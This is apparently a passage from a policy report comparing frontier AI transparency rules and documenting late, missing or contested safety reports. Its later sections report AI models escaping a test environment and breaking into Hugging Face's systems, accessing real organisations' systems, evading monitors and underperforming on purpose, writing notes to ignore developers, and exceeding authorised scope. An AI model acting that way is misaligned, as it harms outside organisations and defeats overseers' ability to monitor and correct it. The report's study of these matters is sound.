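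The state laws don't explain how to treat compute that a developer spends on generating training data. The European Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities:

| Counts towards the EU line | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and red teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
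| Training the models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs teach the new one |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Most of the experiments that make up the bulk of a developer's computing budget therefore don't count towards any model's total. Leaving them out is sensible for deciding which models are large, but it means the EU figure can't be used to measure how much of a developer's research the rules cover.

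### What "substantially modified" leaves open

In the three states, an update to a frontier model needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. None of the laws defines the phrase, but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could use the amount of extra training and another the gains on dangerous-capability tests, so the same update might require a report from one company but not the other.

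A rule based on extra compute would miss some important updates, because a short training run can greatly improve a model's reasoning. A rule based on test scores would catch more of them, but the developer would have to test every candidate update. It is also unclear whether a change outside the model's weights counts as a modification. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 Pro, which only adds computation to each answer, isn't a modified model.

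Under EU rules, a developer's own update doesn't create a new model, because the Commission treats everything the developer does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer still has to keep the model's documentation current and continue assessing its risks. Ten releases from one pre-training run could count as a single model, so coverage could look much higher when measured by model under EU rules than when measured by release.

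The rule is different when another company makes the change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that would be 10^26. For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for companies that can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify the model in this example would be below the first threshold and above the second, so whether it has to report could depend on whether the original developer kept its compute secret.

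### China's filing of services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, but not their assessments.

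The measures set no thresholds for compute or dangerous capabilities. The assessments focus largely on the content a service produces, including politically forbidden material, discrimination and privacy violations. A company may have to file for a public chatbot built on a small model but not for a much more capable model that only its own engineers use.

Some of the 857 Chinese releases counted earlier may be part of services that passed an official assessment, even if they have no published result. The filing shows that some testing took place, but outsiders can't tell whether it covered cyberattacks or biological weapons.

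### Six invented cases

The table below applies these rules to six invented models. It assumes that all the Illinois duties have taken effect, that the developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that cases A, B, D and E are available in all three states and the EU but not in China. The same company develops A, B, C and E. The three states share a column because their laws give the same result in every case.

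| Case | California, New York and Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Public model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, developer's revenue $10 billion | Public report with safety results | Confidential report | None |
| B. Small model trained on A's outputs, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | None | Probably none | None |
| C. Internal model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Confidential summary | Probably none | None |
| D. Public model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, start-up's revenue $100 million | Public report, no safety results required | Confidential report | None |
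| E. Update of A with a further 10^25 FLOP | Public report if "substantially modified", otherwise none | Covered by updates to A's confidential report | None |
| F. Chinese open-weight model, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, offered in the EU and California | None | Confidential report | Confidential filing if the developer also runs a qualifying public service there |

Only A is certain to get a public report with safety results. E might get one, depending on a test that the developer writes for itself.

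B is the hardest case to classify in the EU. Its own training is below the line, and the compute used to train A doesn't count. The compute used to generate A's outputs does count if the data are private, however, and it could be large. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. If A uses 400 billion parameters per token and generates 7.5 trillion tokens, the cost is:

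2 × (4 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding this to the 4 × 10^24 for training brings B's total to exactly 10^25, and any more data would put it over. The company could remove the 6 × 10^24 from the total by publishing the generated data, but that would help competitors copy A.

B could arguably be treated as part of A rather than as a separate model. The company made B by distillation, which the European Commission mentions as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If B counts as further development of A, the company has to include it in A's risk assessment, however much compute B itself used. If B had its own large pre-training run, it looks more like a new model. Either way, B is above the EU's separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, so the company would have to provide basic documentation and publish a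 summary of the training data.

C gets no public report under any of the regimes. In the three states, the company's internal-use summary may cover it, possibly in a few lines alongside other models. The EU's duties apply to models that a developer places on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Under a recital to the Act, its model rules also shouldn't apply to purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. C could fall outside that exemption if the company relied on the model to run a product. If the company planned to release C later, it might also have to notify the Commission during training.

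D shows how much the revenue threshold matters. At the prices used earlier, 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $480 million, nearly five times the start-up's yearly revenue. But investors can pay for the training, and their money doesn't count as revenue. The start-up could release a model as large as A and have to publish little more than a product description in the United States. In the EU, it would have the same safety duties as its larger rival.

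Model F's compute is only 15% of the American threshold, so California requires no report on it, however capable it is. F is above the EU threshold even if its developer has overestimated the compute by the permitted 30%, because the true figure would still be 1.05 × 10^25. The EU exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

F's developer could still contest the classification by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. This may become easier as leading models improve, because the Commission doesn't treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of ability. The developer would have to provide the evidence, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. The developer couldn't rely on good safeguards, because the Commission considers them a way to manage a model's risks, not evidence that it has none.

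### The case for compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts. Large training runs need chips and money set aside in advance, so the developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it can't know how the finished model will score on a test of biological knowledge. A law triggered only by dangerous capabilities would give little warning, and a developer that tested its model poorly or not at all might never find out that the law applied to it.

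Compute is also a single number that combines a model's size with the amount of training data. Two developers can calculate it in much the same way even if their models are good at different things. Tests are harder to standardize. For example, a legal threshold of 50% on the virology test described earlier would have covered OpenAI's o3 on one version but not on the other.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well but the third poorly, as the wide estimate for Claude Opus 4 showed.

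Few developers seem likely to keep training compute just below a threshold of 10^26 operations only to avoid reporting. Writing a report costs very little compared with the roughly $160 million for a training run of that size, and few companies would want to sell a weaker model to avoid the paperwork. They would have more reason to stay below the threshold if it also triggered expensive security measures or legal liability.

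### The case against them

The main objection is the one raised earlier, that better training methods let smaller runs match larger ones. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of g each year, a model that once took compute C₀ reaches a legal line L after:

t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln(g)

Training a model as capable as A initially takes 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold of 10^26. If the compute required falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, the range of estimates cited earlier, it will reach the threshold in about eight months to 1.9 years. After that, another developer could match A, including any serious risk that A's report described, without owing a report in any of the three states.

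Distillation can make the gap appear much sooner. B might match A on some dangerous tasks within weeks of A's release, despite using about 1% of the compute. A developer can also release B more cheaply and to more people, which could make it the more important model for misuse. The California legislature recognized part of this problem in the law's findings (AGORA's copy of the statute). It wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

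A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will pass 10^25 and eventually 10^26 training operations. A larger share of reports would then describe models with little catastrophic risk, and a rising number of reports could give the false impression that coverage of dangerous models was improving.

The EU has more ways to correct these mistakes than California or New York. The Commission can change the thresholds without a new Act, and it can designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could therefore designate B after release. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute.

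The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The EU uses it as a starting presumption and can add or remove individual models, which seems better than relying on compute alone. But officials have to notice a small but dangerous model before they can designate it, and the developer of a model below the compute threshold doesn't have to send them the test results that would reveal the danger.

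## Late, missing and incomplete reports

In 2025, when reporting in the United States was still voluntary, Google, OpenAI and xAI released prominent models with model cards that were late or missing. In 2026, after California's law had taken effect, OpenAI published its reports on time, and critics instead questioned what it had left out and whether it had followed its own safety framework.

The reporting lag measures how late a report is:

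L = date of first safety report − date of release

A report published on release day has a lag of 0, and one published beforehand has a negative lag.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to the public on 25 March 2025. It labelled the model "experimental" and claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety results. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on significant new public models. In Seoul in 2024, it promised to report publicly on capabilities and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in its risk assessments.

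PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes what happened next in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the company considered the release experimental. Six days later, Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing. Google didn't answer the magazine's questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, alongside a "preview" version that was essentially the same model.

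The card was six pages long, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The first version didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and a longer report followed in late June.

In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers for each release. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK institute was among the testers of Gemini 2.5. Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

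PauseAI argues that the late model card broke the spirit of Google's promise to assess risks before deployment. But Google could have assessed the risks in time and kept the results private, and neither set of commitments gives a deadline for publishing a report on a model. PauseAI's other accusation, that Google broke its promise to explain how governments were involved, is much stronger. Reporters asked Google about this directly on 9 April, and in late August it was still being criticised for not answering.

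It is hard to tell how much effect the criticism had. The card appeared a week after Fortune's article, but that was also the day of the preview release, so Google may have already planned to publish it then. The 28 April addition looks more like a response to the criticism, because it covered the subject reporters had asked about.

Calling a public release "experimental" would be a weaker excuse under California's law. A company could try to claim the exemption for development and evaluation, but it would struggle to justify that for a model anyone could use for free. But the law would apply only to models above the compute threshold, and Google hasn't disclosed Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute.

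### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a technical safety report. According to Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model", since reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini outperform it on many benchmarks.

This argument is partly persuasive. If the White House commitments cover only models more powerful than the frontier at the time of release, they didn't cover GPT-4.1. A model weaker than o3 is also unlikely to give an attacker much help that o3 couldn't, and o3 had a system card. But a safety report also describes how readily a model refuses harmful requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks. Both depend on the model's training, and a less capable model can do worse on them. A company building a product on GPT-4.1 couldn't learn from o3's system card how well GPT-4.1 resists misuse.

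About a month after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI put some test results for the model on a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. A researcher who accepts any published safety result would record a lag of about 30 days, while one who requires a system card would record a missing report.

OpenAI's argument would not matter under California's compute threshold, because a model above the threshold needs a report even if its developer sells a better model. If GPT-4.1 was below the threshold, OpenAI could leave out the report regardless of how the model performed on benchmarks.

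xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Its model card bears the date 20 August, which gives a lag of 42 days, almost twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 20 August is the date of a revision, the first version came out earlier and the true lag is shorter.

### Comparing the lags

| Model | Release | First system card or model card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
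| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Undefined |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day | 0 days |
| GPT-5.6 preview | June 2026 | Same day | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | 0 days |

An average of these lags would be misleading because it leaves out models with no card, so it can be lower when a card is never published than when it is published late. The average for the three models from 2025 would be 32 days, with GPT-4.1 left out. If OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4.1 after 100 days, the average would have risen to about 55 days. The share of releases that had a card within a certain time is a safer measure because it counts models with no card. Of the same three models, none had a card on release day, one had a card within 30 days and two had one within 60. After that, the share stays at two-thirds for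 as long as GPT-4.1 has no card.

The lag also depends on when each group of users got access. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and published a card the same day, so the lag for those partners was zero. Everyone else got the model in July, when a card had already been public for weeks, so their lag was negative.

A report published quickly isn't necessarily useful. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's and drew similar criticism. The lag also depends on which information is counted. Readers waited 22 days for any card on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 days for a mention of outside testers and about three months for the longer report.

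### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within weeks of California's new law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under it. The group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI had published the model's system card on time.

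GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, which the company used at the time to rate models on severe risks. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when a high cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI believed that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but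 acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The criticism seems fair even if OpenAI's reading is right, because OpenAI explained the rule in the same document that reported the model's compliance with it. Outsiders therefore had no chance to object to the interpretation before the model was released. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to settle, because outsiders would need a better test than the ones OpenAI used.

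### Missing risk tiers in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI names it as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

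In its second complaint, made that September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times during the year by not following the new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework as a promise to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

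OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document describes how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had used much the same words when it announced the new framework in May. In its reply, OpenAI didn't explain why the cards have no tiers, and it relied on ratings from the Preparedness Framework, which it no longer names as its framework under California law.

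The new framework is worded less strictly than the complaint suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area better handled by monitoring after release. It has three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls these exploratory too, except for AI self-improvement.

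The system cards also contain more about these subjects than the absence of tiers implies:

| Category | Tiers in the framework | Related information in the system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | GPT-5.6 rated High, Astra rated Critical |
| CBRN | Three | GPT-5.6 rated High for biological and chemical risk |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | GPT-5.6 rated below High for AI self-improvement; tests of Astra's alignment and its ability to evade monitoring |

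The missing tier label makes little practical difference for cyber offense, because readers can work out Astra's tier themselves. Tier 3 covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the Critical rating in almost the same terms.

The missing tier assignment matters much more for loss of control. A Tier 2 model matches an expert human on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and that it could "sometimes" evade them during certain sabotage tasks. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6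 models. These findings don't show whether OpenAI considers Astra to be in Tier 1, 2 or 3. "Sometimes" may fall short of "reliably", but only OpenAI can say what it counts as "reliably", and assigning a tier would have forced it to do so.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what it promised to publish. Under the framework, OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with California's transparency report. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch. It never expressly promises to publish the tiers.

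The Midas Project still has a reasonable case for its reading. OpenAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If it did that for Astra, the tiers are among the results of the assessment, which California requires large developers to summarize publicly. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could answer that the tiers weren't "appropriate and practicable" for these models, or that the law requires only a summary, not every result.

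The complaint looks strongest on loss of control, where OpenAI had written tiers and then run closely related tests, though a court would still have to decide how much the qualifying phrases excuse OpenAI. It looks weakest on manipulation, where there were no tiers to assign.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, points out that the California law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. This gives a company a reason to write vague rules. Critics had something specific to check in OpenAI's three tiers, but a rival with a looser framework would be much harder to accuse of breaking it.

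### California's response

The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million, or about 2% of the estimated $160 million cost of a training run at California's threshold. The fine would probably matter less to OpenAI than a ruling on how closely it must follow its framework.

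After the February complaint, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It took public action only after a different event in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By early October, the office had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The office added in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

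California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

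IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims about misleading safety statements and unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. It doesn't mention risk tiers, so the suit doesn't confirm the Midas Project's complaint. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under the frontier AI law. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

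In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responds that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on either account.

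### Reports that change after publication

A report published on time can lack information that the company adds later. After Google added the outside testers to its Gemini card, the page showed only the new version. PauseAI documented the change by linking to copies that an internet archive had saved in April and May. Without such copies, outsiders could easily miss a revision made without public notice and might conclude that the information had been there from the start.

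OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the Astra card. By 29 September, 26 days after publication, the log had six entries. In some, OpenAI added information, such as limits on what the alignment tests can show. In another, it said it had corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly. It also removed a chart to avoid confusion. OpenAI doesn't mention risk tiers in any entry, so the log contains no sign that it changed the card in response to the Midas Project's complaint.

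A log like this is much better than a silent revision, but it doesn't replace the earlier versions. The HealthBench entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so readers need a saved copy to see how large the error was. Revisions also affect researchers who score the contents of reports, because a team that read the Astra card on 8 September and another that read it on 30 September could reach different scores without either making a mistake.

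Adding models to an existing report can also distort the measured reporting lag. OpenAI added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, but the top of the page still gives 3 September as the publication date. A program that used that date for the two models would record their report as published 19 days too early. For its August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead published a separate card and labelled the models by month, because the July versions were still in use in some products. This makes it much easier to tell which results belong to which version.

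A model's published scores can change after launch. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the comparison figures for earlier models come from recent versions and may differ from those it published at launch, so an older model's score in the new card could describe a version that didn't exist when the model came out. Twenty-five days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a passage about an automated method for finding attacks. The passage is marked "Added August 3, 2026", so readers can at least tell that it wasn't available at launch.

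### Why cases can't give a rate

These cases help find loopholes that a count of missing reports would not reveal. One company used the label "experimental" to delay a card, another cited its own stronger models to justify not writing one, and some disputes were over wording that the company itself had written. One well-documented case can also disprove a claim that a company always reports at launch.

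Publicized cases can't show how often reporting fails, because journalists and campaigners have little reason to write about a report that came out on time. Suppose developers make 100 releases in a year and publish late reports for ten of them. If the press covers eight of the late reports and two of the 90 that were on time, 80% of the reports in the news are late, compared with 10% of all reports.

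All the cases here concern well-known American companies, whose releases attract close attention. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases by Chinese developers, and hardly any of those releases caused a public dispute of its own. A list of famous cases could therefore overstate the failure rate for leading models and understate it for the rest.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Both Midas Project complaints concern OpenAI, so they don't show whether its rivals follow their own frameworks more closely. To estimate how often reports are late, missing or incomplete, researchers would have to choose which releases to study before knowing how each was reported, save every report on the day it appeared, and check it later for changes.

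## Models used inside companies before or without release

The reporting lag starts at a model's release, so it cannot be calculated for a model that the developer never releases. The closest substitute is the time from the first known internal use to the first public safety information. Outsiders have to reconstruct both dates, mostly from what the companies wrote afterwards, and the date of first internal use is often only approximate.

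The table covers seven models that OpenAI or Anthropic used in 2026 before releasing them, or without releasing them at all.

| Model | First known internal use | First public safety information | Form | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | By about May | 20 July | Blog post | None announced |
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | In training in May or June | 21 July | Incident report | Never intended |
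| Anthropic's "internal research test model" | Between April and July | 30 July | Incident report | Not intended |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By August | 14 August | Company-wide risk report | None planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | In training by August | August | Blog post | 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September | 28 September | Press leak, then a company statement | Shelved |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By October | None identified | Mathematical manuscripts only | None announced |

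Astra is the only one of the seven with its own system card, and also the only one that OpenAI or Anthropic released.

### What the companies disclosed, and when

Around May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The public first learned about the model's safety two months later, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model could work alone for very long periods, and during limited use by staff it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring, then restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post.

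Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 July, OpenAI added that this model was a research prototype "never intended for public release" and that the company had deactivated it. Until then, a reader could reasonably have expected the model to go on sale with a system card.

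The full technical report followed on 26 August, along with an independent report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the prototype Internal Model 1 and described it as one of several research models that it had begun training in May and June. It also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed early signs of the misbehaviour in late May. OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after connecting its models to the attack, but nearly two months after those first signs.

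OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had public names. The third was an "internal research test model", which Anthropic did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic described this third model as its latest and reported that the model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, but revealed little else about it.

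Anthropic published this account a week after starting the review, but the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Without the review, the public might never have learned that the third model existed.

Astra is the one case where a safety warning came before a release. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen safeguards. It wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. The remark, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, doesn't specify how many models Altman meant or how serious the problems were.

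The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI then confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reports its work to users (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). She added that it was less prone to laziness than earlier models. If OpenAI had released the model, it would probably have published a system card, and California's law might have required a report. Instead, the public got a few sentences, which shows that a cautious decision can leave outsiders with less information than a release would.

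OpenAI has published the mathematics model's proofs but apparently no safety findings about the model. Anthropic has also publicised the abilities of an unreleased model. An Anthropic mathematician used a "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

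### A system card without a general release

A developer can report on a model at length without offering it to the general public. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's Latest Models*, a personal web page by pbogden, Anthropic invited only selected partners to use the model, mainly organisations that maintain critical software.

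Mythos Preview is a weaker precedent for models that stay entirely in-house, because outside organisations were using it. That would normally count as deployment under California's law, so Anthropic may have had to publish a report anyway. The same web page cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme. Limited access can become wider than planned, which is a good reason to publish a card at that stage rather than wait for general release.

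### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports don't depend on a model launch. The first, *Risk Report: February 2026*, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In a separate report on sabotage, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its most capable model and the one its staff used most, for tasks including coding and generating data. Opus 4.6 was also publicly available, so the first Risk Report revealed more about how Anthropic used a released model internally than about unreleased models.

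The report was soon out of date. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR pointed out that the report's conclusions didn't apply to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model. METR also found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research, partly because it relied on a survey about model use. METR questioned the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how much detail they asked for.

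The second report came out on 14 August and was 186 pages long. It covered Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of "many different exploratory versions of models" that it trains but doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026)). The public therefore knows that other such models exist, but not how many there are or how Anthropic decided which to discuss.

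Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its best tests, as a security researcher explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were not running on 133 million chats with contractors (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The eleven-month lapse wasn't tied to any one launch, so it would have been easy to leave out of a system card. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, now credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal that it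 didn't have to, provided the company isn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders can't check.

A periodic report can also arrive long after a model comes into use. If reports come out every T months, and each covers the period up to d months before publication, the wait W for a model that Anthropic chooses to include is:

d ≤ W ≤ T + d

The August report covered the period to 15 July, so it was published about one month after its cut-off. If reports are six months apart, the longest gap Anthropic plans, a model that staff began using just before a cut-off would be covered in a report about one month later, and one they began using just after it would be covered about seven months later. A company can train a model, use it heavily and replace it in that time.

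### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosing incidents

OpenAI's new disclosure rules followed an incident it had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported (CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*). It also conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

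It published those standards on 16 September. Under the new process, described by Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
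| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating an incident, but it may delay details for security or legal reasons. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The disclosure process covers incidents at every stage from development to deployment, including those that harmed no one (Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026)). It can therefore produce public information about a model that will never have a system card.

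OpenAI released six incident reports on the same day, about eleven months after the earliest incident, which was from October 2025. In another incident, an unreleased model from the Astra family had written instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected notes but, at least in the press accounts, gave no total for comparison. The company warned that the six reports were not a complete account of known cases and didn't show how often misalignment occurs.

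If an employee had flagged the early signs in the Hugging Face case on Friday 29 May, and the reviewers had chosen the 12-day track that day, the public report would have been due by 16 June, more than three weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have delayed publishing the details until it had fixed the security flaws involved, and the team that saw the early signs might not have considered them worth flagging.

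The most serious incidents are also likely to be disclosed on the slowest schedule, because they tend to involve other organisations. Some extra time is reasonable, since a company has to warn those affected before publishing, but it doesn't always need much. Anthropic published its July account four business days after identifying the incidents, which involved three outside organisations.

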